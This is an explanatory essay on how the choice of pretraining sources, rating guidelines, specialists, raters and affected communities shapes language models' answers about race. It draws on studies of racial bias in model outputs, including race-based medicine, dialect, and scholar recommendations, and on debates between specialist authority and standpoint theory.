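# Whose knowledge shapes what AI says about race and social identity: the choice of sources, experts and raters

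## How people and sources shape what a language model says about race

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them questions about race and ethnicity, such as where a slur comes from, why a neighbourhood is mostly White, or whether a job advertisement puts some applicants off. Because the answers all have the same even tone, it is easy to forget how many people shaped them. Some people chose the texts the model learned from, some wrote the rules for telling a good answer from a bad one, and others, often paid a small fee per task, applied those rules to thousands of examples.

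In *Advancing Data Equity*, Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 people in the United States who build language datasets. The researchers divide this work into curation, collection, annotation and implementation, and say that human value judgements shape all of it. The question of why Black households in the United States have so much less wealth than White ones illustrates this.

### A question with no answer key

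Some questions about race have factual answers. A household's wealth is what it owns minus what it owes, and the median is the level that half of households are above and half are below. *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter*, a Pew Research Center article (DeSilver, 2026), reports that in 2025 median wealth was $332,100 for White households and $36,800 for Black households, a ratio of about nine to one. A model that gives very different figures for that year is wrong.

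Whether the wealth gap between White and Black households has narrowed depends on how it is measured and from what year. The ratio has halved since 1989, when it was about eighteen to one, but in inflation-adjusted dollars the gap has grown over the same period, from about $169,000 to $295,000. Since 1992, the ratio has also widened, from seven to one. Averages give a different result because a few very rich households pull them up. *The Dynamics of the Racial Wealth Gap* (Aliprantis, Carroll and Young, 2026) puts the average wealth of Black households at about 20 percent of the White average, roughly the same as in 1962. Researchers also have to define the categories. Pew's figures for White and Black households exclude Hispanic people, and the Federal Reserve's report on the survey behind those figures, *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), has appendix sections on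 the definition of "family" and on racial identification.

Economists disagree about what causes the wealth gap between Black and White households. In *Wealth of Two Nations*, Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues follow the gap from 1860 to 2020. They argue that conditions under slavery were so unequal that the two groups would still be far apart even if both had built up wealth on equal terms since Emancipation. They add that the actual terms were worse for Black households, and that capital gains since the 1980s have mostly gone to White households. The economist Brian Marein, in an abstract that appears in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Politically Incorrect Paper of the Day* (2026), objects that average White wealth includes the descendants of 30 million Europeans who arrived between 1850 and 1924 with far less than the native-born, and whose families had caught up by the late twentieth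 century. He attributes most of the contrast between these families and Black households to income. Aliprantis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a simulated economy in which richer households save a larger share of their income and an earnings gap of 40 percent grows into a wealth gap of 74 percent.

These accounts differ less than they seem to. Marein's conclusion applies to groups with "access to comparable economic opportunities", and Aliprantis and colleagues take the earnings gap as given in their simulation. Neither account establishes why Black earnings are lower, which is what much of the political argument is about.

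Values also affect how people respond to a finding. In the same simulation, if a one-time transfer made Black and White wealth equal, half the gap would be back after 30 years unless earnings changed as well. Someone who sees reparations as a way to close the gap will find that discouraging, but it may not matter to someone who sees them as payment of a debt.

### What the model learns from first

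Developers first train a language model on a pretraining corpus, a large body of text that includes web pages, books and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nothing in this procedure marks a statement as true. If far more pages attribute the racial wealth gap to slavery and housing discrimination than to earnings, the model becomes more likely to give the first explanation, whatever its merits.

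Before training, developers run the corpus through a quality filter, an automatic rule or classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) that selects which documents to keep. These filters can remove a larger share of some groups' writing than others'. For instance, a developer might train a classifier to keep pages that resemble encyclopedia articles. That classifier would easily accept an economics paper but might discard a forum thread in which relatives recall how their grandparents lost a house, especially if they write in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak.

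### How people's judgements get into the model

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually train it next on example answers that people wrote, and then on human preferences. The classic method for this last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works as follows.

1. The model writes two answers to the same question. On the wealth gap, answer A might open with slavery and answer B with earnings.
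2. A rater, meaning a person who labels text or scores model answers, picks the better one. The rater works from rating guidelines, the written instructions that define what counts as harmful, biased or good.
3. Many such choices make up the preference data. Developers use them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts the score people would give an answer.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps it near its starting point, so that it does not drift into strange text that happens to score well.

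The same rater could choose different answers about the racial wealth gap depending on whether the guidelines call for the scholarly consensus or for even-handedness.

The reward model usually rests on a short formula, in which r is an answer's score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the fitted scores differ by about 0.4. The training that follows can magnify this mild preference. Suppose the model was equally likely to write either answer at the start, and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, a typical setting. If training reached its mathematical optimum, the model would write A about 58 times as often as B.

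Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, comparing both with the model as it was before this stage. It replaces the score r in the formula above with β × log(p_new / p_old), where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the model gives to an answer before and after training, and β is the strength of the penalty. In theory, both methods lead to the same odds of 58 to 1.

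Raters also give answers labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", and they often disagree. Aggregation combines several raters' judgements into one label or training signal. Under majority vote, an answer that three of five raters call harmful is labelled "harmful", and the label does not record that two raters disagreed. Other aggregation rules preserve the minority judgements.

To find out how far raters agree, researchers often compute Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement they observe with the disagreement they would expect if the same labels had landed on the answers at random:

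alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha is 1 when raters fully agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Suppose two raters label ten answers and differ on two. If half of all their labels are "harmful", alpha is about 0.62. If "harmful" appears only in the two disputed cases, the raters still agree on eight answers, but alpha drops to about −0.06, because two people who nearly always choose "harmless" will agree that often by chance. A low value may come from careless raters, a vague guideline, or people who read the guideline carefully and see the matter differently, and alpha alone isn't enough to tell which.

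### Instructions and retrieved pages

Companies also write principles for their models, sometimes at great length, and some use an AI model instead of a human rater to judge answers against those principles. A principle such as "be fair to the main positions on contested topics" applies directly to the racial wealth gap, but somebody has to decide which parts of that topic are contested.

Later, the company running a service may add a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. Small differences in the wording of instructions can matter. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of a prompt that asked models for short stories. Forbidding stereotypical depictions reduced the number of harmful associations in the stories, but encouraging diverse and inclusive characters made little difference compared with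 giving neither instruction.

Many services also search the web when a user asks a question and give the model the pages they find. If that were only the Marginal Revolution post, the model would have Derenoncourt and colleagues' explanation of today's gap by conditions more than 150 years ago, but not the other factors in their abstract, which are capital gains and incomes that stopped converging. Marein's abstract ends with comparable opportunities, while the blogger goes on to suggest "an income and/or savings gaps" as the most likely cause. The post is fair comment for a blog, but an answer based on it alone would be less complete.

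Retrieval can also fail, or appear to fail, in cruder ways. In August 2026 the comedian Alicia C'est Tout spotted a racist bias in the AI summaries on Google's search page. Saliou (2026) repeated and extended the experiment for the French news site Next in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes*, and reported racist bias in Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. It is hard to tell from outside whether such a result comes from the retrieved pages or from the model.

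### What the tests before release can catch

Developers test a model before they release it, and whoever designs the tests determines which faults developers can find. One standard test, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotyped answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7 percent on it, but may still show biases that BBQ doesn't test for.

Le Jeune and colleagues, most of whom work for the testing company Giskard, got a different result when they had 23 models write about 650,000 stories in ten languages. They fixed one trait of the main character in each story and recorded the traits that the model filled in. Every model produced at least 20 associations that a human panel judged harmful, and one produced 45. In stories by 12 of the models, Jewish characters worked in finance at least twice as often as characters in general. But "harmful" here reflects the judgment of 247 people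 in the United Kingdom, 89.9 percent of them White. The researchers deliberately chose a uniform panel because a mixed one would have disagreed more. They took the median of the harm ratings and used a majority vote to decide whether each association was common in real life, counting a tie as "I don't know".

Language models can show racial bias when they are used as raters. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about 15 short self-introductions, each written in both standard American English and African American English (AAE) with the same content. On average, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to judge the AAE version professional in tone, 69 points less likely to judge its writer educated, and 31 points less likely to judge the writer hireable. All 19 models favored the standard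 American English version on all three questions.

First names had much weaker effects. Replacing a typically White name with a typically Black one in an otherwise identical biography lowered "self-disciplined" by 6 points and raised "hireable" by 3. Törnberg suspects that developers trained against the best-known form of hiring bias and overcorrected. An audit that tested only names and hiring would have missed the dialect effect.

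Törnberg's tests used only fifteen texts and went up to GPT-5, and companies have released newer models since. One could also argue that "professional" means little more than the speech employers expect, and that the models reproduce this convention accurately. Törnberg argues that AAE is fully rule-governed and that nothing in linguistics justifies the penalty. The factual finding is fairly clear, but people would argue about the definition of "professional".

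Calvin Lai, a psychologist at Rutgers University, and M. H. J. Lee looked for bias in the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before they answer. Their study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or images as fast as they can. People are much slower when White shares a side of the screen with "Bad" and Black with "Good" than when the pairings are reversed, and psychologists call the underlying pattern implicit bias. Lee and Lai gave the models a version of this task and measured effort by counting the tokens in their intermediate steps. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) reports that the models used more tokens on information that defied common stereotypes than on information that confirmed them.

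Extra reasoning steps do not necessarily lead to a biased answer, since they might correct a stereotype. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured bias in the answers themselves. Its test has a model assign each word on a list to one of two groups. A score of 0 means no lean, and 1 means every word follows the stereotype. Reasoning before answering reduced the bias, but only in some cases. *From Minds to Models* (2026) examined the emotional tone of ChatGPT's open-ended answers about different racial groups and found weak differences that depended on the method of analysis. Tone is an uncertain measure of bias, because an answer about discrimination will contain more negative words whatever associations the model has.

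### Who should have the influence

People hold four broad views on who should choose the texts, raters and rules that shape a model's answers about race, and how. Some want trained specialists, such as historians, economists and linguists, to set the guidelines and judge the answers, because weighing the evidence takes study. Others would give that authority to the communities being described, because their members know from experience what outsiders overlook. A third group favours a representative sample, meaning people whose make-up matches the population's, because they think everyone the model serves should have a say. A fourth holds that nobody should use these choices to advance a social agenda, and that developers should aim for accuracy and political neutrality.

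## The case for scholars and trained specialists

Many questions about race are factual, and the common answer can be wrong. American homeowners once signed covenants promising not to sell to Black buyers. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court stopped courts from enforcing these covenants, but owners could still write them until Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968. Someone who half remembers the case may say that it banned the covenants. A legal historian knows that it didn't, but a rater without that training may well prefer the mistaken answer.

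Adding raters does not help if most of them share the same mistake. If five raters each have a 40 percent chance of picking the right answer, and they judge independently, the majority will be right 32 percent of the time. With 101 such raters, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. The majority of five specialists who are each right 80 percent of the time will be right 94 percent of the time. This is the core argument for letting specialists write the rating guidelines and judge the answers, at least on questions that have a right answer.

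### Race-based medicine

Medicine has the best-documented example. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes an experiment in which half of the White medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who held these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower.

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude for beliefs of this kind. Four physicians wrote nine questions: three on lung capacity, two on kidney function, and one each on skin thickness, pain threshold, brain size and the genetic basis of race. The researchers asked each model every question five times, and two physicians checked every answer for debunked claims.

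All four models correctly answered that White people do not have larger brains than Black people, and nearly all their answers on genetics were sound. On skin thickness, all four described racial differences that do not exist. GPT-4 was right about pain thresholds in all five runs, while Claude sometimes gave a biological explanation for a nonexistent difference. The lung answers were wrong only when the question mentioned a Black patient. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes included race in the kidney calculation even when the question didn't mention it.

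Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that muscles release, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The standard 2009 equation used creatinine, age and sex, then wrongly multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. If a White patient's result was 55, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level would get 64. Doctors usually treat a value that stays below 60 as a sign of kidney disease, so only the White patient would get a diagnosis. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (2025), a guidance article on health software, links the multiplier to late diagnoses and referrals among Black patients. In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended an equation without the multiplier.

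In 2023 the chatbots were giving an answer that specialists had taught until two years earlier. That counts against this view, though it was also specialists who withdrew the equation.

Later tests had mixed results, partly because they measured different things. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, gave two models the false statements from the earlier experiment on medical trainees. Gemini Pro rated 24 percent of them as at least possibly true, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4 and 12 percent for the trainees. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, reran Omiye and colleagues' nine questions on Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. Its answers on lung capacity, brain size and genetics did not repeat the old claims, but some of the other errors recurred.

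Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, recovered the kidney multiplier from models' answers. They described 20,000 invented patients by age, sex, creatinine and race, asked for an estimate for each, and fitted an equation of the 2009 form to the replies. The multiplier for Black patients was 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.153 for GPT-4 and 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's multiplier was larger than the one in the equation that specialists had abandoned. All three models date from 2023 and 2024.

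Reasoning models have not done better than GPT-4 at describing who gets which disease. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 patient cases covering 18 conditions. In 14 of the conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, at least one racial group's share of the cases differed from American figures by more than 20 percentage points. An earlier study found this in 12 conditions for GPT-4. Docking and colleagues suggest that the models may describe the typical patient every time instead of a realistic mix. If a disease is somewhat more common among Black people, nearly all the invented patients could be Black.

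Recent results on pain treatment are more reassuring. Young and Matthews gave 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same cases with only the patient's race and sex changed. None of their 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The evidence is weaker for opioids, since a smaller study in the same paper could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Across models and settings, the share of responses giving the same White man the high opioid dose ranged from 6 to 93 percent. In radiology, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) reports no significant racial differences in GPT-5's accuracy on text cases, and small ones for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

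A model can recommend equal doses and still get the kidney equation wrong, so these newer results do not show whether the old errors are gone. None of these studies tested the models released in late 2026 on Omiye and colleagues' questions.

Different errors need different specialists. A nephrologist could supply the 2021 equation and tell raters to mark down any answer that uses the multiplier. To correct the invented patients, developers would need an epidemiologist who knows the real distribution of each disease. Either specialist could also write example answers for training or questions for pre-release tests.

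Omiye and colleagues think human feedback may already have corrected some answers on notorious subjects such as race and genetics, though companies disclose too little to confirm it. That would fit their results, because most raters can recognise a claim about brain size as racist, but noticing that a kidney formula is out of date takes training.

### Who counts as an expert

Developers have long used people they call experts, often without explaining the term. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) searched the titles in dblp, a computer science bibliography, for phrases such as "domain expert" and "expert knowledge". From 712 results, they kept 112 papers that described building a machine-learning system. They coded what made someone an expert, when in development the experts took part, and what the experts did. They split the papers between them, and both coded a tenth to check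 that they applied the categories the same way.

Of the papers, 51 gave no explicit criterion for expertise, and 29 gave too little information to infer one. The "experts in biology" in one paper were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Where papers gave a basis, it was usually a degree, a certificate or a job, and sometimes years of experience. The list of bases has no separate entry for lived experience.

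The main roles were as follows. A paper could count under more than one.

| Role | What the expert did | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| Source data provider | Labelled or supplied data for training or testing | 37 |
| Informant | Explained or checked facts about an established process | 32 |
| End user | Tried out the system | 29 |
| Consultant | Gave background on the problem | 18 |
| Designer | Helped decide what the system should do | 4 |

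Díaz and Smith argue that this treats experts as textbooks. In just four cases, experts helped decide what an algorithm should predict. This matters for questions about race because a historian who can only mark answers right or wrong cannot object that the question is badly put.

The review covers only papers whose titles mention experts, and some of their subjects, such as ventilators and telephone fraud, have little to do with race. It is evidence about a habit in published research, and companies that hire specialists today may brief them better.

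### Where specialists disagree

The larger difficulty is that specialists often disagree, even in medicine. The physicians in Omiye and colleagues' study objected when GPT-4 wrote that "normal" lung values are 10 to 15 percent lower for Black people. Yet Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) explain in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* that studies still find average differences in lung function between racial groups after adjusting for age, sex and height. Specialists disagree about what causes these differences and what doctors should count as normal.

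A lower standard for Black patients will hide disease if dirty air and hazardous work account for the gap in lung function between Black and White Americans, but if they don't, a single standard will label some healthy people as ill. In 2022 researchers published an equation that averages across groups and leaves race out, and the main American and European lung societies now recommend it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that using it still amounts to assuming that harmful exposures explain 62 percent of the gap. If the old equations predicted 3.5 litres for a White person and 3.0 for a Black person of the same build, the new one would predict about 3.3 for both.

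Who benefits from the change depends on what the test is for. A Black patient may now get a diagnosis sooner, while a Black applicant to a fire service may fail the breathing test. In 1978 American regulators required a racial adjustment for cotton workers to protect Black applicants from discrimination. Two medical societies have kept race in their calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures because the calculators lost too much accuracy without it, which the societies thought unfair to underserved patients. A guideline telling raters to reject every medical formula that includes race would therefore be too broad.

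Specialists can also agree on the facts and disagree on a definition. Two definitions of antisemitism compete for use in universities, governments and companies. In 2016 the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted a working definition that calls antisemitism a perception of Jews that may take the form of hatred. It adds eleven examples, most of which concern Israel, and builds on a text that the historian Dina Porat helped to draft. In 2021 a group of scholars, including the historians David Feldman and Amos Goldberg, published the Jerusalem Declaration as an alternative. It defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews" and lists positions on Israel that are not antisemitic in themselves.

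Suppose a rater has to label this sentence: "Israel has been a racist state since its founding, and a single state with equal rights for Jews and Palestinians should replace it." One of the IHRA's examples of antisemitism is "claiming that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavor", so a rater using that definition would probably choose "antisemitic". Under the Jerusalem Declaration, neither criticism of Israel's founding principles nor support for a single state with equal rights is antisemitic in itself, so a rater using it would probably choose "not antisemitic".

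Applying either definition takes judgment. The IHRA text calls for considering the overall context, and the Jerusalem Declaration does count it as antisemitic to deny Jews in Israel the right to live there as Jews and as equals. Both definitions treat the claim that Jews secretly control the banks as antisemitic. But five raters using guidelines based on one definition could all give the sentence about Israel the same label, while five using the other could all give it the opposite label. The perfect agreement within each group would not help a developer decide which definition to use.

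The dispute over what racism is is about both definitions and evidence. In the structural account, racism is a feature of institutions that keep one group above another, whether or not anyone intends it. The sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva has argued for this account since the 1990s, and in *Racism Without Racists* he treats colour-blindness as a way of explaining away racial inequality. Stephan and Abigail Thernstrom, a historian and a political scientist, defended colour-blindness in *America in Black and White*, arguing that policy should treat people as individuals without regard to race. The economist Thomas Sowell argues in *Discrimination and Disparities* that unequal outcomes are not in themselves evidence of discrimination, because groups differ in age, location and much else.

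A bank might apply the same credit-score rule to everyone and turn down a larger share of Black applicants. Someone who takes a structural view of racism could call the rule racist because it perpetuates past disadvantage. Someone who takes a colour-blind view could call it fair because it ignores race, and say that the question to examine is why the scores differ. Research can show how much of the difference in refusals remains among applicants with equal scores, and how well the scores predict repayment, but not whether "racist" is the right word for the rule. A developer who consults only sociologists may get a different guideline from one who consults only economists, which is a good reason to record which experts were consulted.

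### Which scholars the models recommend

A developer, journalist or student may now ask a language model which specialists to consult. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to recommend physicists. Most of the names belonged to real scientists, but the lists overrepresented White scholars and underrepresented Asian ones compared with the field. They also favoured senior and highly cited people.

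In a second paper with the same main title, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) had 22 models list physicists and tried to improve the lists. Asking for a diverse list made it more diverse, but more of the names matched no physicist in the database. Letting Gemini models search the web reduced gender and ethnic diversity. Nothing they tried improved both accuracy and balance.

They measure balance with a score called parity:

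parity = 1 − ½ × Σ |p − q|

Here p is a group's share of the list, q is its share of the field, and the sum runs over all groups. If three groups make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of a field and 70, 20 and 10 percent of a list, parity is 0.8. In that field, a list of one person from the largest group scores only 0.5, however fair the choice was, so longer lists tend to score higher simply because they are longer.

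A third *Whose Name Comes Up?* paper (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) extended the audits to 43 models and six disciplines, including sociology and psychology. Asking for ten names instead of one lowered the share of named scholars who worked in the right field by about 42 percentage points. Sociology was among the three disciplines with the least accurate lists. Larger models and reasoning models were more accurate but no more representative. The newest models tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are from 2025.

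*Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found no significant difference by gender, race or country between models' lists of 50 scholars and the real make-up of the fields. The length of the lists may partly explain this. When models choose references for a paper, however, *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that they favour male authors and whichever group is in the majority, and that instructions to be fair barely help. Models also sometimes invent references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that scientific papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 invented citations, which disproportionately credit prominent and male scholars.

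How much of this is a fault is debatable. Someone looking for the leading authority on a subject may want the most cited person. The audits of recommended scholars also infer ethnicity from names, which is unreliable for individuals. They count gender, ethnicity and citations but not the range of views, which matters most for a contested question. They do not check, for example, whether a list of scholars of racism includes both Bonilla-Silva and Sowell.

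### Disclosing disagreement and weighing evidence

Defenders of specialists can reply that disagreement is normal in any field, and that a good specialist knows how to report it. There is no serious dispute about brain size, and a model should not present one. An answer on lung function should give the measured averages, explain that the causes are in dispute, and name the equation that lung societies now recommend. Economists who disagree about the racial wealth gap can at least test their explanations against the same historical data. In each case, the weight given to a view would depend on the evidence for it, regardless of its popularity.

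This works less well for definitions. More governments have adopted the IHRA text than the Jerusalem Declaration, but those were political decisions and do not make it the better definition. An answer to a user can describe both, but a developer labeling the sentence about Israel has to choose one or keep a separate label for each. Governments that demand objectivity from AI may object to either choice.

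Another specialist will usually have to judge the evidence, too. Díaz and Smith recommend that developers state what kind of expertise they relied on and why, so that outsiders can see whose knowledge set the standard. That would have helped only a little with the kidney equation, because a panel of nephrologists in 2010 would probably have approved the multiplier even if their expertise had been well documented. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, medical student activists led the early effort to reconsider race in clinical equations, and the professional societies followed. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* warns that teams with one kind of expertise can miss the trade-offs, and advises developers to consult from the start with the racial groups that a model will affect.

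## The case for the communities described

There are two reasons to consult the racial groups that a model will affect. Their members may know things that outsiders miss, and they may be entitled to a say because they live with the consequences. People often give both reasons at once, but the second would still apply even if outsiders knew just as much.

Suppose raters have to label the remark "You're so articulate", which a manager makes to a Black colleague after a meeting. It sounds like praise, but many Black professionals have heard it often enough to notice the surprise in it, and might label it mildly insulting. A White rater who has never been the target of such a remark may well label it harmless. The argument from knowledge is that a Black rater is more likely to have understood the remark. The argument from fairness is that Black people should help decide how a model treats it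 even if everyone understands it equally well.

### What standpoint theory claims

The argument from knowledge comes from standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and social scientists began to develop in the 1970s. One of them, Nancy Hartsock, adapted the Marxist idea that workers can see how a factory really runs in a way its owners cannot. Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), gives a textbook summary in three claims:

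1. What people know depends partly on their social position.
2. Marginalised people have some advantages in gaining some kinds of knowledge.
3. Research should take account of both facts.

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a philosopher at Georgetown University, is a well-known critic of how activists apply the theory, but he does not dispute these claims. He cites Liam Kofi Bright's argument that they follow from ordinary empiricism plus a modest view of society. People learn from experience, and society gives different groups different experiences and different reasons to look into them. For example, a person whom landlords repeatedly reject has some evidence of discrimination and a motive to collect more, while an applicant who is always accepted has neither.

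The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave the best-known account of how this works for race. In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990) and earlier essays, she describes Black women who worked as servants in White homes. They saw White families up close without belonging to them, a position Collins calls the "outsider within". It let them compare what their employers said about race with how those employers behaved. Collins treats every group's view as partial, including that of Black women, and thinks groups get closer to the truth by exchanging views.

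The philosopher Sandra Harding treats standpoint theory mainly as advice about where research should start. Researchers who begin from the lives of marginalised people will ask questions that would not occur to them otherwise, and they should examine their own assumptions as strictly as their data. Harding calls this "strong objectivity". It requires more rigour than ordinary science, and researchers from outside marginalised groups can practise it too.

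Fraser, a philosopher whom Mounk interviewed, says it is very difficult to find academic work claiming that belonging to an oppressed group automatically makes a person right, though critics often attack this cruder version of the theory. Scholars in the field know that oppression also damages people's knowledge, for instance by keeping them out of places where others learn. The usual claim is also limited to the subject of oppression itself. Black Americans may have an advantage in understanding how discrimination works on them, but the claim does not extend to unrelated subjects such as kidney function.

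Standpoint theorists say that people have to achieve a standpoint, because experience alone leaves too much unexplained. Many women in the early 1970s had left jobs to escape a boss's advances, and most regarded it as a private misfortune. In 1975 a group of women in Ithaca, New York, compared their stories, saw the pattern, and settled on the name "sexual harassment". They needed the group to turn their separate experiences into knowledge that others could use. Because experience alone doesn't produce a standpoint, some members of an oppressed group can sincerely accept the prevailing view of their group.

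A language model developer who recruits Black raters through an online platform, pays them per task and never lets them talk to one another gets their experience but, according to standpoint theory, may not get a standpoint. The theory implies that a smaller group with time to compare cases and argue about the rating guidelines could be more useful.

### Who gets into the room

Táíwò's objection starts from a phone call with Helen, a freelance journalist, who offered to hand him a story about a poor Black neighbourhood because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor and had not grown up in such a neighbourhood. His parents came from Nigeria under an immigration law that favoured skilled workers, and their education and money helped him into advanced classes and then university. These advantages led to his call with Helen, but they also made his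 life unlike the lives in the story.

Táíwò thinks that wherever influential people meet, such as in a newsroom or at a conference, the members of a group who are present have come through schools, visa rules and hiring committees that kept most of the others out. If everyone else defers to them, the group's most advantaged people end up setting its agenda, which he calls elite capture. It also gives those who defer an excuse not to find out for themselves.

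Technology companies are exposed to this problem because their advisers on race usually need professional contacts and free time during the workday, and their raters need at least an internet connection and good written English. If a user asks a model how to behave when police search a car, people who have been searched many times could contribute a lot to the answer, but few of them are likely to be on an advisory board. A Black law professor may know the case law better than they do but know less about what happens during a search.

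Defenders reply that specialists and company staff also belong to an elite, so the objection is no reason to leave the decision to them. Táíwò himself says that deference is often an improvement on what came before, and that the person deferred to may well know more than the others in the room. Defenders also argue that he is criticising a habit of deference rather than standpoint theory itself. If people achieve a standpoint through work with others, handing authority to whoever fits the category misapplies the theory. Both replies seem right to me as far as they go, but they leave the developer with a harder job than hiring a diverse panel.

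Táíwò proposes building new rooms instead, and his example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. In April 2014 the city switched its supply to the Flint River, and within a month residents were reporting discoloured water with an alarming smell. The state's environment department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. It later produced a report that put lead within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents recruited outside scientists, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and showed that the report was wrong. The campaign eventually helped win a $600 million settlement.

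Neither the residents nor the scientists could have done this alone. Residents noticed the water's colour and smell, but lead in water has neither, so they needed a laboratory to detect it. The scientists needed people who had a reason to distrust the official figures and had access to hundreds of kitchens. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch was Black, like many of the residents, but that shared identity did not protect them.

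### Whether oppression itself teaches

The philosopher Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people are often better informed about oppression, because they tend to have more relevant experiences and a stronger motive to understand them. But Dror argues that this advantage depends on circumstances, and that an outsider who listens, reads and cares enough could learn the same things. Dror therefore rejects the stronger idea that living through oppression gives people knowledge that others cannot have in principle. It also follows that privileged people can often be blamed for their ignorance, because they could have learned.

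If Dror is right, a well-read White sociologist could rate answers about racism as well as a Black rater, and the case for community experts becomes more like the case for specialists. But Dror allows one exception, for claims whose truth depends on what an experience is like, and it may cover much of what raters do. For example, whether "You're so articulate" is humiliating depends partly on how it feels to the people who hear it, and raters have to judge that feeling when guidelines define harm by its effect on the target.

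Group membership can also be reason enough to hire someone when it makes relevant knowledge more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose 60 percent of a group's members recognise a coded insult, but only 20 percent of other people do. A majority of five randomly chosen members will recognise it 68 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for five outsiders. Membership would add nothing if developers could test every applicant for this knowledge, but they cannot write a test for insults they have never heard of. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, similarly allows social position to stand in for sources of knowledge that nobody can observe directly. The post recommends seeking out evidence from oppressed people without deferring to them completely, and leaves open whether there are moral reasons to go further.

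Other philosophers defend a stronger advantage. *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* compares socially disadvantaged people to experts such as doctors and mechanics, and accepts that the comparison requires explaining where their expertise comes from. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether oppressed people might have an advantage in their emotions as well as their beliefs. Someone whose anger alerts them to an injustice before they can explain it might be a useful rater, though anger can also be mistaken. Experiments are needed to find out how much group membership helps in practice, and philosophers on both sides have mostly left these to others.

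### A say for those who bear the harm

A separate argument rests on fairness. *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All*, an essay by Shobita Parthasarathy and Jared Katzman in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology (2024), argues that people affected by decisions about a new technology should have a say in them, whether companies or public officials make those decisions. Disability activists have long made the same demand with the slogan "Nothing about us without us". If a model keeps describing Black neighbourhoods as dangerous, the people who live there may lose customers and house sales, while the developer loses very little.

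Dror's doubts do not apply to this argument, but Táíwò's objection is stronger against it than against the argument from knowledge. An unrepresentative adviser may still know something useful, but one whom the company picked and the community cannot replace has no authority to consent on anyone's behalf.

Fairness also does not settle whose say counts when a decision affects several groups. The two competing definitions of antisemitism lead to opposite labels for the sentence calling Israel a racist state. Jews have an obvious claim to be heard because the label is meant to protect them, and so do Palestinians, because applying it may remove their descriptions of their own history. Jews also disagree among themselves. Many large Jewish organisations support the IHRA definition, while many of the scholars behind the Jerusalem Declaration are Jewish. A developer who promises to follow "the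 community" still has to choose which group to follow, and whose views within it.

A community's right to be heard cannot change facts, such as the median wealth of Black households. The fairness argument is stronger when deciding how to word an answer, what counts as harm and whether to build a system at all.

### From consultation to control

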